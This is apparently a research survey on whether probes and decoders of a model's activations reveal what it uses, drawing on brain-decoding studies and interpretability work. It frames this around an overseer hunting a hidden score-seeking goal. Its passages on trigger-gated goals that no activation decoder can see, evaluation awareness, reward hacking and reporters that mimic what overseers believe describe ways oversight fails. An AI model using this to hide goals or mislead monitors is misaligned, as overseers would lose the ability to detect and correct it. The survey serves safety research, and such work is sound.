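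The relevant null space for such a decoder therefore depends on everything the model does after the chosen layer. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how outputs respond to small changes in a layer's activations and finds no response along 86–94% of the dimensions. It concludes that a behavioural test would miss almost any alteration to a steering vector. This is an overstatement, because a change in a random direction would have 6–14% of its squared length in the dimensions that affect outputs, and would usually be detectable. A change goes undetected only if it is small and confined to the null dimensions, and then only on the inputs tested. Even so, the model could have a great many internal differences that no output on those inputs would reveal.

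### What later tokens can still read

A state that is null for the next token can also be potent for a later one, because attention lets later positions draw on earlier activations. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how training on next-token prediction produces such states. An error at a later token sends a training signal back through attention to earlier positions, which reinforces computations there that would have helped predict that token. The same weights also operate at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position appears at others.

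One of their toy tasks begins with random tokens and continues with whichever tokens most often followed an "A" in the random part. While the model reads the random part, recording that the previous token was an "A" doesn't help it predict the next token, but it needs that information later to predict the continuation. When the researchers blocked the training signal from later positions, two-layer models couldn't learn the task.

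How much real language models prepare in this way seems to depend on size and task. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found little deliberate preparation in models as small as GPT-2 and more in larger ones. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained to find paths held substantial information about distant tokens, while models trained on an artificial grammar mostly held information about the next few. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, disturbed groups of directions while models were writing. Disturbing the high-variance directions closest to the current prediction changed the text immediately, while disturbing the next group changed it only several tokens later.

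The length of text a decoder has to predict therefore matters, just as it did for the decoder that had to predict force one step ahead. Suppose that early in a long reply, the medical model already has a plan to end with reassurance. Reporting this plan would barely improve the decoder's score if it is scored on the next token, but would help if it is scored on the whole reply, unless the ending is already predictable from the rest of the reply.

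### Goals that stay in the weights

A monkey's preparation was in its neurons for anyone to record. A goal may not be in a model's activations at all. The weights might contain a component that acts only when some trigger is present, for instance signs that nobody is checking the answers. In its simplest form:

a = max(0, t − b)

Here t measures how strongly the trigger is present, b is a threshold, and the component adds a × v to the activations, where v is the direction that changes the model's behaviour. When t is below b, a is zero, so the component adds nothing. Two models that differ only in v, one harmless and one not, therefore have identical activations on every text without the trigger. No decoder that reads only those activations can distinguish the models, whatever its training target. The states (2, 2) and (3, 1) are an easier case, because a decoder trained on labels or on the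 activations themselves could separate them.

This is the language-model counterpart of a memory held in connections, and the same doubt applies to it. Real components rarely switch off completely, and the comparisons of fine-tuned models with their originals showed traces of narrow training even on unrelated text. A goal that looks absent may be weakly active, and a more sensitive decoder could then find it. If the goal is fully inactive, the overseer needs an input that activates it.

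Choosing that input is harder than choosing a flash. Wolff and colleagues used a flash with no tilt, so any tilt they decoded afterwards must have come from the volunteer. A prompt that mentions graders will produce a representation of a grader in any competent model's activations, even one without the goal of scoring well. The overseer would have to give the same prompt to a comparable model without the goal and look for a difference, or find a prompt that activates the goal without mentioning it. Both are difficult when nobody has guessed what the goal is.

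## Brain patterns that can be decoded but are not used

Even if an overseer finds a prompt that brings a representation of the grader into the medical model's activations, and a probe detects it, that representation may not affect the model's answer. Neuroscientists have faced this problem since they learned to decode what people are looking at from brain scans. The brain activity that researchers use to work out what someone saw may have no influence on what that person does next.

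### Patterns that track mistakes

An fMRI scanner tracks blood flow, which rises where neurons are active, and records it in small blocks of brain called voxels. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, scanned people while they sorted shapes into three categories. They compared two parts of the visual system. Retinotopic cortex comes early in visual processing and forms a map of the retina. The lateral occipital cortex (LOC) comes later and responds to the shapes of objects. They could decode the shape's category from the pattern of activity across voxels in both areas.

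If people rely on a pattern to make a judgement, the pattern should be stronger on trials they get right than on trials they get wrong. Williams and colleagues found this difference in the lateral occipital complex but not in retinotopic cortex. They concluded that the brain uses only some of the patterns that a researcher can decode.

This doesn't mean people could do the task without retinotopic cortex, since the LOC gets visual input through it. When someone answers wrong, the early areas may have registered the shape correctly and the error may have arisen later. The evidence about the LOC is also indirect, because a lapse of attention, for example, could blur the LOC's pattern and separately cause a wrong answer. Showing that the pattern determines the answer would require changing the pattern.

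### The decoder's dictum

Many studies don't compare their decoding with behaviour. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the inference behind these studies the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. According to the dictum, if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. By "represents", they mean that the pattern carries the information and has a function in the system because it does.

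It does have a respectable rationale. A neuron roughly adds up its inputs, each with its own weight, and so does a linear classifier. If the classifier can extract something from a brain region in one step, a neuron that receives signals from the region should be able to do so too. The classifier thus serves as a stand-in for the rest of the brain. Researchers who reason this way already reject nonlinear classifiers, because those can extract things that the brain itself couldn't. (A decoder that is itself a language model is highly nonlinear.)

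Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also too powerful, because they use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, neurons in primary visual cortex (V1) that prefer the same edge orientation sit together in columns about 2 mm across. A typical voxel is larger than that, so it should mix the orientations. Classifiers can still decode orientation, and researchers disagree about why. Voxels may sample some columns more than others, V1's map may have a large-scale bias, or the edges of the stimulus may produce distinctive activity.

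Higher decoding accuracy in a brain region doesn't show that the region matters more. In one experiment, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from area MT, although most neurons in MT respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 do. In another, fMRI did not reveal the identity of faces in a part of the monkey brain where recordings from single neurons showed it clearly.

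Linking decoding to behaviour, as Williams and colleagues did, is an improvement, but Ritchie and colleagues argue that it isn't enough. A region might carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, but in a format that later regions can't use. They propose starting from a psychological model that predicts behaviour and applying it to the layout of the brain patterns. For example, signal detection theory, a model of decisions from noisy evidence, implies that people decide faster when the evidence is far from the boundary between two answers. In two studies, people did respond faster to pictures whose brain patterns were farther from a classifier's boundary.

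This is better evidence because the format the classifier reads now predicts something about the decision, but it is still a correlation. A clear picture might produce a distinctive pattern and also be easy to recognise for some other reason.

### Who receives the information

In Claude Shannon's theory of information, a signal travels from a transmitter through a channel to a receiver. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) draws on this theory to argue that a physical difference counts as information only if it makes a difference to a receiver. Its example is a temperature gauge wired to a heater. If the heater runs whenever current flows, the current means "on". If each pulse switches the heater to its other state, the same pulse means "on" at one moment and "off" at the next. Someone measuring only the wire could not tell which meaning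 the current had.

An experimenter analysing a brain scan can use information that no part of the brain can. Neighbouring neurons in V1 respond to neighbouring points in view, so a researcher can work out a stimulus's position from the location of the activity. Other brain areas receive signals from those neurons, but the signals don't carry information about where in the brain the neurons are. A classifier can also combine voxels from the whole of V1, while a neuron in the next area, V2, gets input from only a small patch of it.

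De-Wit and colleagues therefore favour experiments that specify a receiver and test what affects it. They praise a study that recorded simultaneously from V1 and a later area, V4. Inducing fast rhythms in V1 increased activity in V4, and inducing slow rhythms in V4 increased activity in V1.

The experimenter is the right receiver for some purposes, as when doctors use a scan to find out whether a coma patient is conscious. Similarly, an overseer who only wants a warning before the medical model gives bad advice can use a probe that predicts it, even if the model does not use the pattern the probe reads. But if the overseer wants to know why the model gives its advice, the relevant receiver is the rest of the model.

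### Deleting what a probe can read

Researchers can control what a language model learns from and can alter its activations directly, which is rarely possible with a brain. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks of an older kind than today's language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. They then used a probe to predict the tense of new sentences from the networks' representations. For one network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on ordinary sentences. Guessing would have scored 50%.

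Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been learned from a large body of text. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance. In another test, networks compared the first letters of two strings, and a probe could detect whether a string contained a "c" even when the c's occurred at random and were irrelevant to the task.

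The medical model also trained on a lot of text about exams, grades and rewards before it was trained to give medical advice. A probe for those concepts might therefore work regardless of what the later training did to the model's goals.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, altered the activations. They trained a linear probe on the final layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted the direction that the probe relied on. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

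h′ = h − (w · h)w

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). Other directions may encode the same property, so the researchers trained another probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

| | Part of speech | Start of a phrase |
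|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy before deletion | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| BERT's word prediction, intact | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| After deleting the property | 61.9% | 94.2% |
| After deleting as many random directions | 89.7% | 93.8% |

A decoder could recover both properties, but only removing part of speech harmed prediction. The last row is a control, because deleting many directions can damage a model regardless of what they contain.

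These figures are for words that BERT could see in its input. When the words were hidden, as they are in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. A model can use a property in one layer but not in another, so a test at a single layer can't show that the model never uses it.

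Their method of deletion was also too destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Removing information about each word's grammatical role took 779 deletions, more than the 768 entries in BERT's activations. Word prediction accuracy fell to 8.7%, but the same number of random deletions lowered it to 4.7%, so the fall was not evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles.

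Two newer methods need only one deletion per class. Removing part of speech lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9% with one method and 90.2% with the other, while random deletions hardly changed it. So BERT does use part of speech, but apparently much less than the original 32-point drop suggested.

### The best probe is rarely the best lever

Even when a model uses a concept, the direction that best detects it may be a poor direction in which to push the activation. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is the concept plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the noise, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). But the concept affects only the first entry, so adding more of the concept means adding (1, 0). Pushing along (1, −1) would also change the second entry, which doesn't depend on the concept.

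Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, Σ describes how activations vary among examples of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. In the example above, the formula gives nearly (1, −1) when λ is small, because it corrects strongly for variation within a class, and the plain difference of averages, (1, 0), when λ is large.

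They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare directions fairly, they scaled each push to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of averages than the best probing direction was. If an overseer pushes the medical model along a reward probe's weights and nothing happens, the model may still use the concept, and the overseer should try directions closer to the difference of averages.

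A probe for something a model uses can also rely on features the model barely uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder to break down the direction of a truth probe into features, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

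Deleting 16 items that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 items that only the probe relied on and 1% for random items. The gap is partly due to selection, because the researchers had picked the shared items for their influence on the answer. On statements they had not used to pick the items, the gap was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%). Deleting the probe-only items shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as deleting the shared ones. An overseer who judged the deletions by the probe's reading would therefore have preferred the less effective one.

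Some probe directions do affect a model's output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that steering Qwen2-7B along a direction learned from correct and incorrect answers changed its results by 9.1 percentage points, while steering it along a random direction had no significant effect. Researchers therefore have to test each decodable concept to find out whether the model uses it.

### From a concept of reward to the pursuit of reward

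If a decoder can find a concept of testing or reward in a model, the model distinguishes some situations from others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could separate tests from ordinary use in all six open models it examined, but that the models' outputs only partly expressed the distinction. The medical model might represent whether a conversation looks graded, just as it represents whether a conversation is in Spanish, and give the same advice whether or not it looks graded.

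The natural next step is to steer the model with the concept, which can change what it does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found such a change when steering several layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at once. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a direction for "this is a test" may overlap with a direction that produces refusals, so adding it could make a model refuse more often even if the model's belief about being tested had no influence on refusal.

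The same could happen if an overseer added a vector for "this will be graded" to the medical model's activations and its replies became more reassuring. To find out why, the overseer could repeat the experiment on two copies of the model, one that has learned that its grader prefers reassurance and one that has learned that its grader prefers bluntness. The possible explanations predict different results:

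| What adding the vector does | Grader prefers reassurance | Grader prefers bluntness |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a score-seeking model surer that it will be graded | More reassuring | Blunter |
| Makes a model that ignores its score surer that it will be graded | No change | No change |
| Adds reassurance directly | More reassuring | More reassuring |

Opposite changes in the two copies would be good evidence that the model acts on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues used the same kind of contrast when they trained copies of o3 to hold opposite beliefs. Here the contrast would also test whether the vector's label is accurate.

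The overseer would need controls, such as a random vector that disturbs neutral text equally, to show how much any disturbance of that size changes the replies. Measuring the quality of the advice would also help, since a damaged model may stop pursuing a high score only because it can no longer do anything well. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) includes such a check, subtracting a direction associated with reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) and recording both how often the model exploits its grader and how often it completes the task.

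If pushing a model's activations along a decoded direction doesn't change its behaviour, the test may have been unable to detect a change. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map could read the truth perfectly from a model's activations, yet small pushes along that direction had no consistent effect on how often the model told the truth to a rival. Without any push, the model never told the truth in those conversations, so the rate could only rise and the experiment would have missed any push towards lying.

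### States the model never enters

Interventions can also mislead by creating activations that no text would produce. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. A researcher who combines the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that exhaustive swapping of this kind produces points outside the natural region for almost any shape of region. They also measured how far activations depart from the natural region under three common techniques, including adding a difference of averages and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

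Some departures are harmless because they lie entirely in output-null directions. Others activate parts of the network that are silent in normal operation. One of their toy circuits sorts lists of four numbers into two classes. The A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The circuit has three units and answers A if any of them is active. Two of the units respond to A inputs, and the third computes

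u = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is zero for all four inputs. The average A input minus the average B input is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which u is 0.5 and the other two units are zero. The circuit now answers A. A researcher would probably conclude that the vector contains what the circuit uses to recognise A, but the answer came through a unit that no ordinary input activates.

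The vector in this example is a difference of averages, which researchers commonly use for steering. A vector that steers a model effectively can therefore still give a false picture of how the model normally works. Adding a grader vector to the medical model might produce flattering replies through components that never operate when it talks to patients. Grant and colleagues extend the same circuit to show that an intervention can also appear to do nothing in the contexts tested but change behaviour in others.

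Researchers can keep interventions closer to natural states. Grant and colleagues trained theirs to stay near the average of real activations that had the intended properties. In a small synthetic network, this cut the departure from natural activations by more than three-quarters without reducing accuracy. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface on which natural ones lie, because a straight line may leave that surface. An overseer could also replace one of the medical model's activations entirely with one from another real conversation. That avoids an impossible state at that point in the network, but it changes the symptoms and the language along with the belief about the grader.

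Keeping interventions close to natural activations reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. A more direct check is to find the components that carry an intervention's effect and see whether they are ever active in ordinary conversations. In the toy circuit, this check would have exposed the third unit.

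## Brain-to-text decoders that scored as well on noise

Altering a model's activations can show whether the model uses the information a decoder found, but only if the decoder got that information from the activations. A decoder that contains a language model can write a plausible sentence from any input, so a good score may not mean that it decoded anything from that input. Researchers ran into this problem with decoders meant to turn brain recordings into text.

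### From scalp recordings to sentences

Implanted electrodes can already help some paralysed people communicate. EEG would spare them the surgery, but the skull weakens and blurs the signal. Many attempts to get text from EEG have used ZuCo, a public set of recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. An eye tracker recorded which word each person was looking at, so researchers can match a stretch of EEG to each word. They summarise each stretch as 840 numbers describing the signal's strength at different frequencies. A neural network converts these numbers into input for a pretrained language model such as BART, which writes the sentence. Training raises the probability of the words the person read.

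Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, pointed out that earlier studies had tested such systems with teacher forcing, in which the decoder predicts each word from the correct previous words, even if its own predictions were different. Teacher forcing is a standard way to train a language model, but in a test it reveals much of the answer. Suppose someone read "The film was surprisingly good" and the decoder's first word is "He". The tester replaces "He" with "The" before asking for the second word, and by the end the decoder has "The film was surprisingly". A language model can suggest "good" from those words without a brain recording. A patient using the device would have nobody to supply the correct words.

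Jo and colleagues trained one copy of the system on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each copy on both. Their main score, BLEU-1, is roughly the percentage of the decoder's words that also occur in the real sentence. With BART as the language model, the results were:

| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1 with teacher forcing | BLEU-1 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
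| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score, while replacing the EEG with noise barely changed it. For one test sentence, taken from a lukewarm film review, the decoder trained on EEG and the one trained on noise both wrote the same garbled line about a bad movie when teacher forcing was used. Without it, the EEG decoder wrote that someone "was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the noise decoder wrote about a graduate of the University of Virginia.

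One test hinted that the EEG recordings helped. With a different language model, T5, and no teacher forcing, the copy trained on EEG scored 16.64 on EEG and 15.42 on noise. But a copy trained and tested only on noise scored 15.54, and on a second selection of the data it came within half a point of the EEG system. The recordings therefore added about a point at most.

### Why the decoder had no need of the brain

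A decoder learns to use a brain recording, like a hidden goal, only as far as it improves the decoder's predictions. The previous words already narrow down the next one a great deal, and EEG is noisy, so the decoder could improve its predictions much more by learning how film reviews and Wikipedia articles are worded than by learning anything about brains. Without teacher forcing, it often began with "He was", a safe guess because much of the text is biographical.

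These results show that these systems got almost no information about language from these EEG recordings, not that EEG contains none. Teacher forcing also isn't the only shortcut. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that some studies tested their decoders on new participants who had read the same sentences as the training participants. A decoder could do well on such a test by remembering the sentences.

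### Later systems and a subtler shortcut

In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) attribute such results to the dataset. They tested eight models on ZuCo and could not distinguish the models' scores on EEG from their scores on noise. They argue that a person's EEG drifts so much from day to day that a decoder needs many recordings of the same sentence. So they had two volunteers silently recall sentences, some of them 16 times over several days. The decoders no longer had to write text, only to produce a list of numbers close to the one a language model assigns to the sentence. For most of the models, the correlation was about 15–17% with EEG and 4–6% with noise.

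This is weak evidence of decoding. The test used new recordings of sentences that could also appear in training, and when the systems had to generate text, EEG still gave them no clear advantage. The noise baseline is also doubtful. For all eight models, each model's noise score is the same to two decimal places on the English ZuCo dataset and the new Chinese dataset, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had run the baseline separately on each.

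In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result on ZuCo itself, without teacher forcing. Their system, SemKey, first estimates a sentence's topic, sentiment, length and predictability from the EEG, then uses these estimates and the EEG to guide a language model. When they replaced the EEG with noise, SemKey wrote gibberish, while an earlier system called GLIM kept writing fluent sentences. This shows that SemKey's output depends on its input, but not that SemKey reads sentences from the brain, since a network trained on EEG might produce gibberish for any unfamiliar input.

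A better sign is that SemKey's sentence was closer in meaning to the real sentence than to 23 others in 16.24% of trials, compared with 4.17% by chance. Some of this improvement could come from coarse information. If half the sentences were film reviews and half were biographical, knowing only which kind the person had read would raise the success rate to about 8%. SemKey recovered only 2.71% of the meaningful words in the real sentences.

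Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones (2025), in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, used MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, to decode words from someone listening to Sherlock Holmes stories. A language model then assembled the words into sentences and filled the gaps. The system scored 25% on BLEU-1 with real recordings and 15% with noise. Without the language model, the scores were 19% and 7%, so adding the language model more than doubled the score on noise.

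A year later, two of the same researchers found a shortcut that this test could have missed. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) examined the method behind the earlier system. For each word, the decoder receives a three-second window of recording, beginning when the word starts. The next word usually starts well within those three seconds, so the two words' windows share most of their data. A network that processes the whole sentence at once can line up the shared parts and infer how long each word lasted. Duration helps it identify the word because "the" is much shorter than "extraordinary".

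The same decoder was also trained on a synthetic signal unrelated to the brain but cut into windows at the same moments. It picked the right word from 50 common ones 22.0% of the time, compared with 22.3% for real MEG. A decoder given only the time between words scored 22.9%. The noise in the 2025 test matched the average and spread of the real signal, but to expose this shortcut, the noise windows also have to overlap as the real ones do. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) reports a similar leak, in which the right sentence could be identified from noise 66.3% of the time when the length of each recording still matched the length of the sentence.

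The remedy was to decode each word separately. Accuracy on real MEG fell to 9.5%, but a synthetic signal without overlap scored only 5.8%, so the lead over noise grew from 0.3 to 3.7 points. The separate predictions also combined much better with a language model and with repeated recordings of the same word. With five recordings per word and a vocabulary of 92 words, the new system's word error rate was 36.6%. Some information about words therefore reaches sensors outside the head, and the new decoder was better at finding it despite its lower accuracy.

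### Training a probe on random labels

Hewitt and Liang had made a similar point about probes seven years earlier. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could do this by detecting how ELMo represents parts of speech, or by identifying each word and memorising its usual label.

To tell these apart, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be labelled a verb and "run" an adjective. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

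Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, a selectivity of 5 points. Another scores 94% and 60%, a selectivity of 34 points. The first probe is more accurate, but it can memorise almost anything, so its 97% is weak evidence about ELMo. The second probe's 94% is better evidence, because that probe does badly when it can only memorise.

In the real results, a small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The network's extra power raised part-of-speech accuracy by only a tenth of a point and led to some odd mistakes, such as labelling "Systems" in a company's name as a plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network had combined two clues, a final "s" and the signs of a proper name, into a category that didn't apply.

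The linear probe scored almost as high on a version of ELMo with random weights in its upper layers (96.3%) as on the trained model, but its selectivity fell to 20.6. Random layers pass on the identity of each word, which is enough to guess most parts of speech.

A control task has to match the shortcut the investigator is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by learning each state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better than this control.

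For the medical model, a probe trained to detect whether a grader is at work might instead detect migraines, if most of the graded conversations were about them. A suitable control would give each complaint a random label, such as "yes" for every migraine conversation and "no" for every rash conversation. If the probe learns those labels just as easily, its success on the real ones could come from recognising the complaint.

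### Should a probe be kept weak?

Selectivity favours weak probes, and some researchers think this is a mistake. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing should measure how much information a representation R contains about a property T. A probe gives a lower limit:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − the probe's average log loss

In their English data, a word's part of speech had 3.61 bits of uncertainty, and their best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. BERT's activations therefore contained at least 3.38 bits about it. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would have shown only 3.11 bits from the same activations. They argue that researchers should therefore use the best probe they can train. They consider it a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task. They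 also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves a lot of it.

But they also prove that, under their definition, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. This is because practically every sentence produces unique activations, from which it could in principle be recovered. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about English rather than about BERT. They recommend comparing the activations with a simpler baseline, such as a representation of the word without its context. For parts of speech in English, BERT's activations gave 0.16 bits more information than this baseline. In six of the eleven languages they tested, BERT added nothing measurable.

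Pimentel and colleagues ask what an ideal reader could learn from the activations, while Hewitt and Liang's method addresses how much of the work the model has already done and how much is left to the probe. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this second question, which they call ease of extraction, is worth asking, but point out that nobody had defined it well. Selectivity is only a rough measure of it. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that we can't tell what the probe exploited, but doesn't show that it cheated. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe, which scored 74.48% on a control task, so a decoder of that kind will tend to look unselective even if it reads the activations well.

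An overseer looking for a hidden goal has good reason to want a powerful decoder, because the goal may be hard to extract. The proof about sentences is less discouraging here because it assumes a single known model. A perfect reader could always tell from the text whether a conversation mentions a grader, but whether the medical model aims at its score is a fact about its weights. Two versions of the model with different aims may have different activations on the same text, and those activations can contain information about the aim that the text lacks. The overseer can use as strong a decoder as they like, provided they check that its answer came from the activations.

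### Controls for a decoder of goals

Suppose a decoder reports that the medical model is trying to get a high score. The overseer could run the decoder again under four other conditions:

| What the decoder receives | What it means if the report stays the same |
|---|---|
| Noise, or activations from a model without the goal | The report doesn't depend on anything particular to this model's activations |
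| The question and no activations | The decoder can guess the answer from the question and its general knowledge |
| Activations from an untrained copy of the model | The decoder is guessing, or drawing conclusions from text that random weights pass on |
| The conversation as text | Any good reader could have reached the same conclusion |

Each control is easy to get wrong. Noise should keep the structure of the real activations, including their number, size and order, or the control will miss shortcuts like the one based on word timing. A decoder trained on real activations may fail on noise only because its training included none, so a second decoder should be trained entirely on noise, as Jo and colleagues did. Shuffling activations between conversations works well as a control for a fact about one conversation, such as the patient's symptoms. But if the medical model aims at its score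 in every conversation, a working decoder should give the same report after the shuffle, so the overseer has to swap activations between models instead.

Removing the activations is the easiest control to run, and researchers have since tried it on activation oracles. When the decoder is compared with a model that reads the text, that model must be strong, because a weak one would make the decoder look better than it is. Pan and colleagues used GPT-4 for this in their impersonation test.

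The controls also show how strong a decoder's report is as evidence. Suppose half of all medical models aim at their score. If a decoder reports this aim for 90% of the models that have it and 85% of those that don't, its report raises the probability that a given model has the aim from 50% to only 51%. A decoder that reports it for 60% of the models that have it and 5% of those that don't misses far more of them, but its report raises the probability to 92%.

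A decoder that passes all these tests is using information from the activations. But it could be using that information to predict what its overseer would believe, and reporting that prediction instead of the model's objective.

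## Eliciting latent knowledge: a reporter that learns to predict its overseer

When a decoder learns from labels, people decide which answers are correct. If something can fool those people, the decoder may learn to give the answers they would believe instead of the true ones, without scoring any worse in training. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on AI alignment theory. They asked how to train a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer.

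### The diamond and the camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an imaginary vault in which an AI guards a diamond. The AI includes a predictor, which takes the vault's camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. People judge some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video this model rates highly.

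Some sequences of actions are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, and the video would still look perfect. To predict that video reliably, the predictor has to compute what the actions do to the diamond and the camera. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, though they don't define knowledge formally. They look for a feature of the predictor's computation that tracks the relevant fact, such as whether the diamond is still there, and helps it predict well, which means the information is both decodable and used.

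"Eliciting latent knowledge" adds a reporter to extract the predictor's knowledge of what happened. The reporter is a decoder that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can supply the right answers only in simple situations, where they can tell what happened. The reporter is trained on those answers in the hope that it will also answer truthfully in complicated situations.

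### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's network might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A person's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

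One possible reporter, the direct translator, goes through the predictor's points in space, finds the diamond and gives the matching answer in human terms. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Their answers to the question about the diamond would be:

| What happens in the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator |
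|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A robber takes it after making the camera show a diamond | No | Yes |

The training data has only situations like the first two, so both reporters have the same loss, and more examples of that kind won't change this. Unlike a silent goal, the truth helps this decoder match its training target, but so does a good model of what people believe. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

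An obvious but incomplete remedy is to find harder examples whose answers are still known. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive the other people watching, and then write the labels. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get some of these examples wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right. This second reporter would fail only when the AI exploited something that no person understands, such as an obscure fact about transistors, and no human operator could have created that example.

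AI assistants might help people label more examples by teaching them more. Christiano and colleagues reply that explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training it did. However much people manage to learn, a reporter that simulates people with that knowledge will fit the data.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this argument into a theorem. In the paper's example, an AI reads weather reports that contain temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its developers ask it whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend directly on it. Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest if it reports its own beliefs. They prove that no training method based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all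 the feedback is correct.

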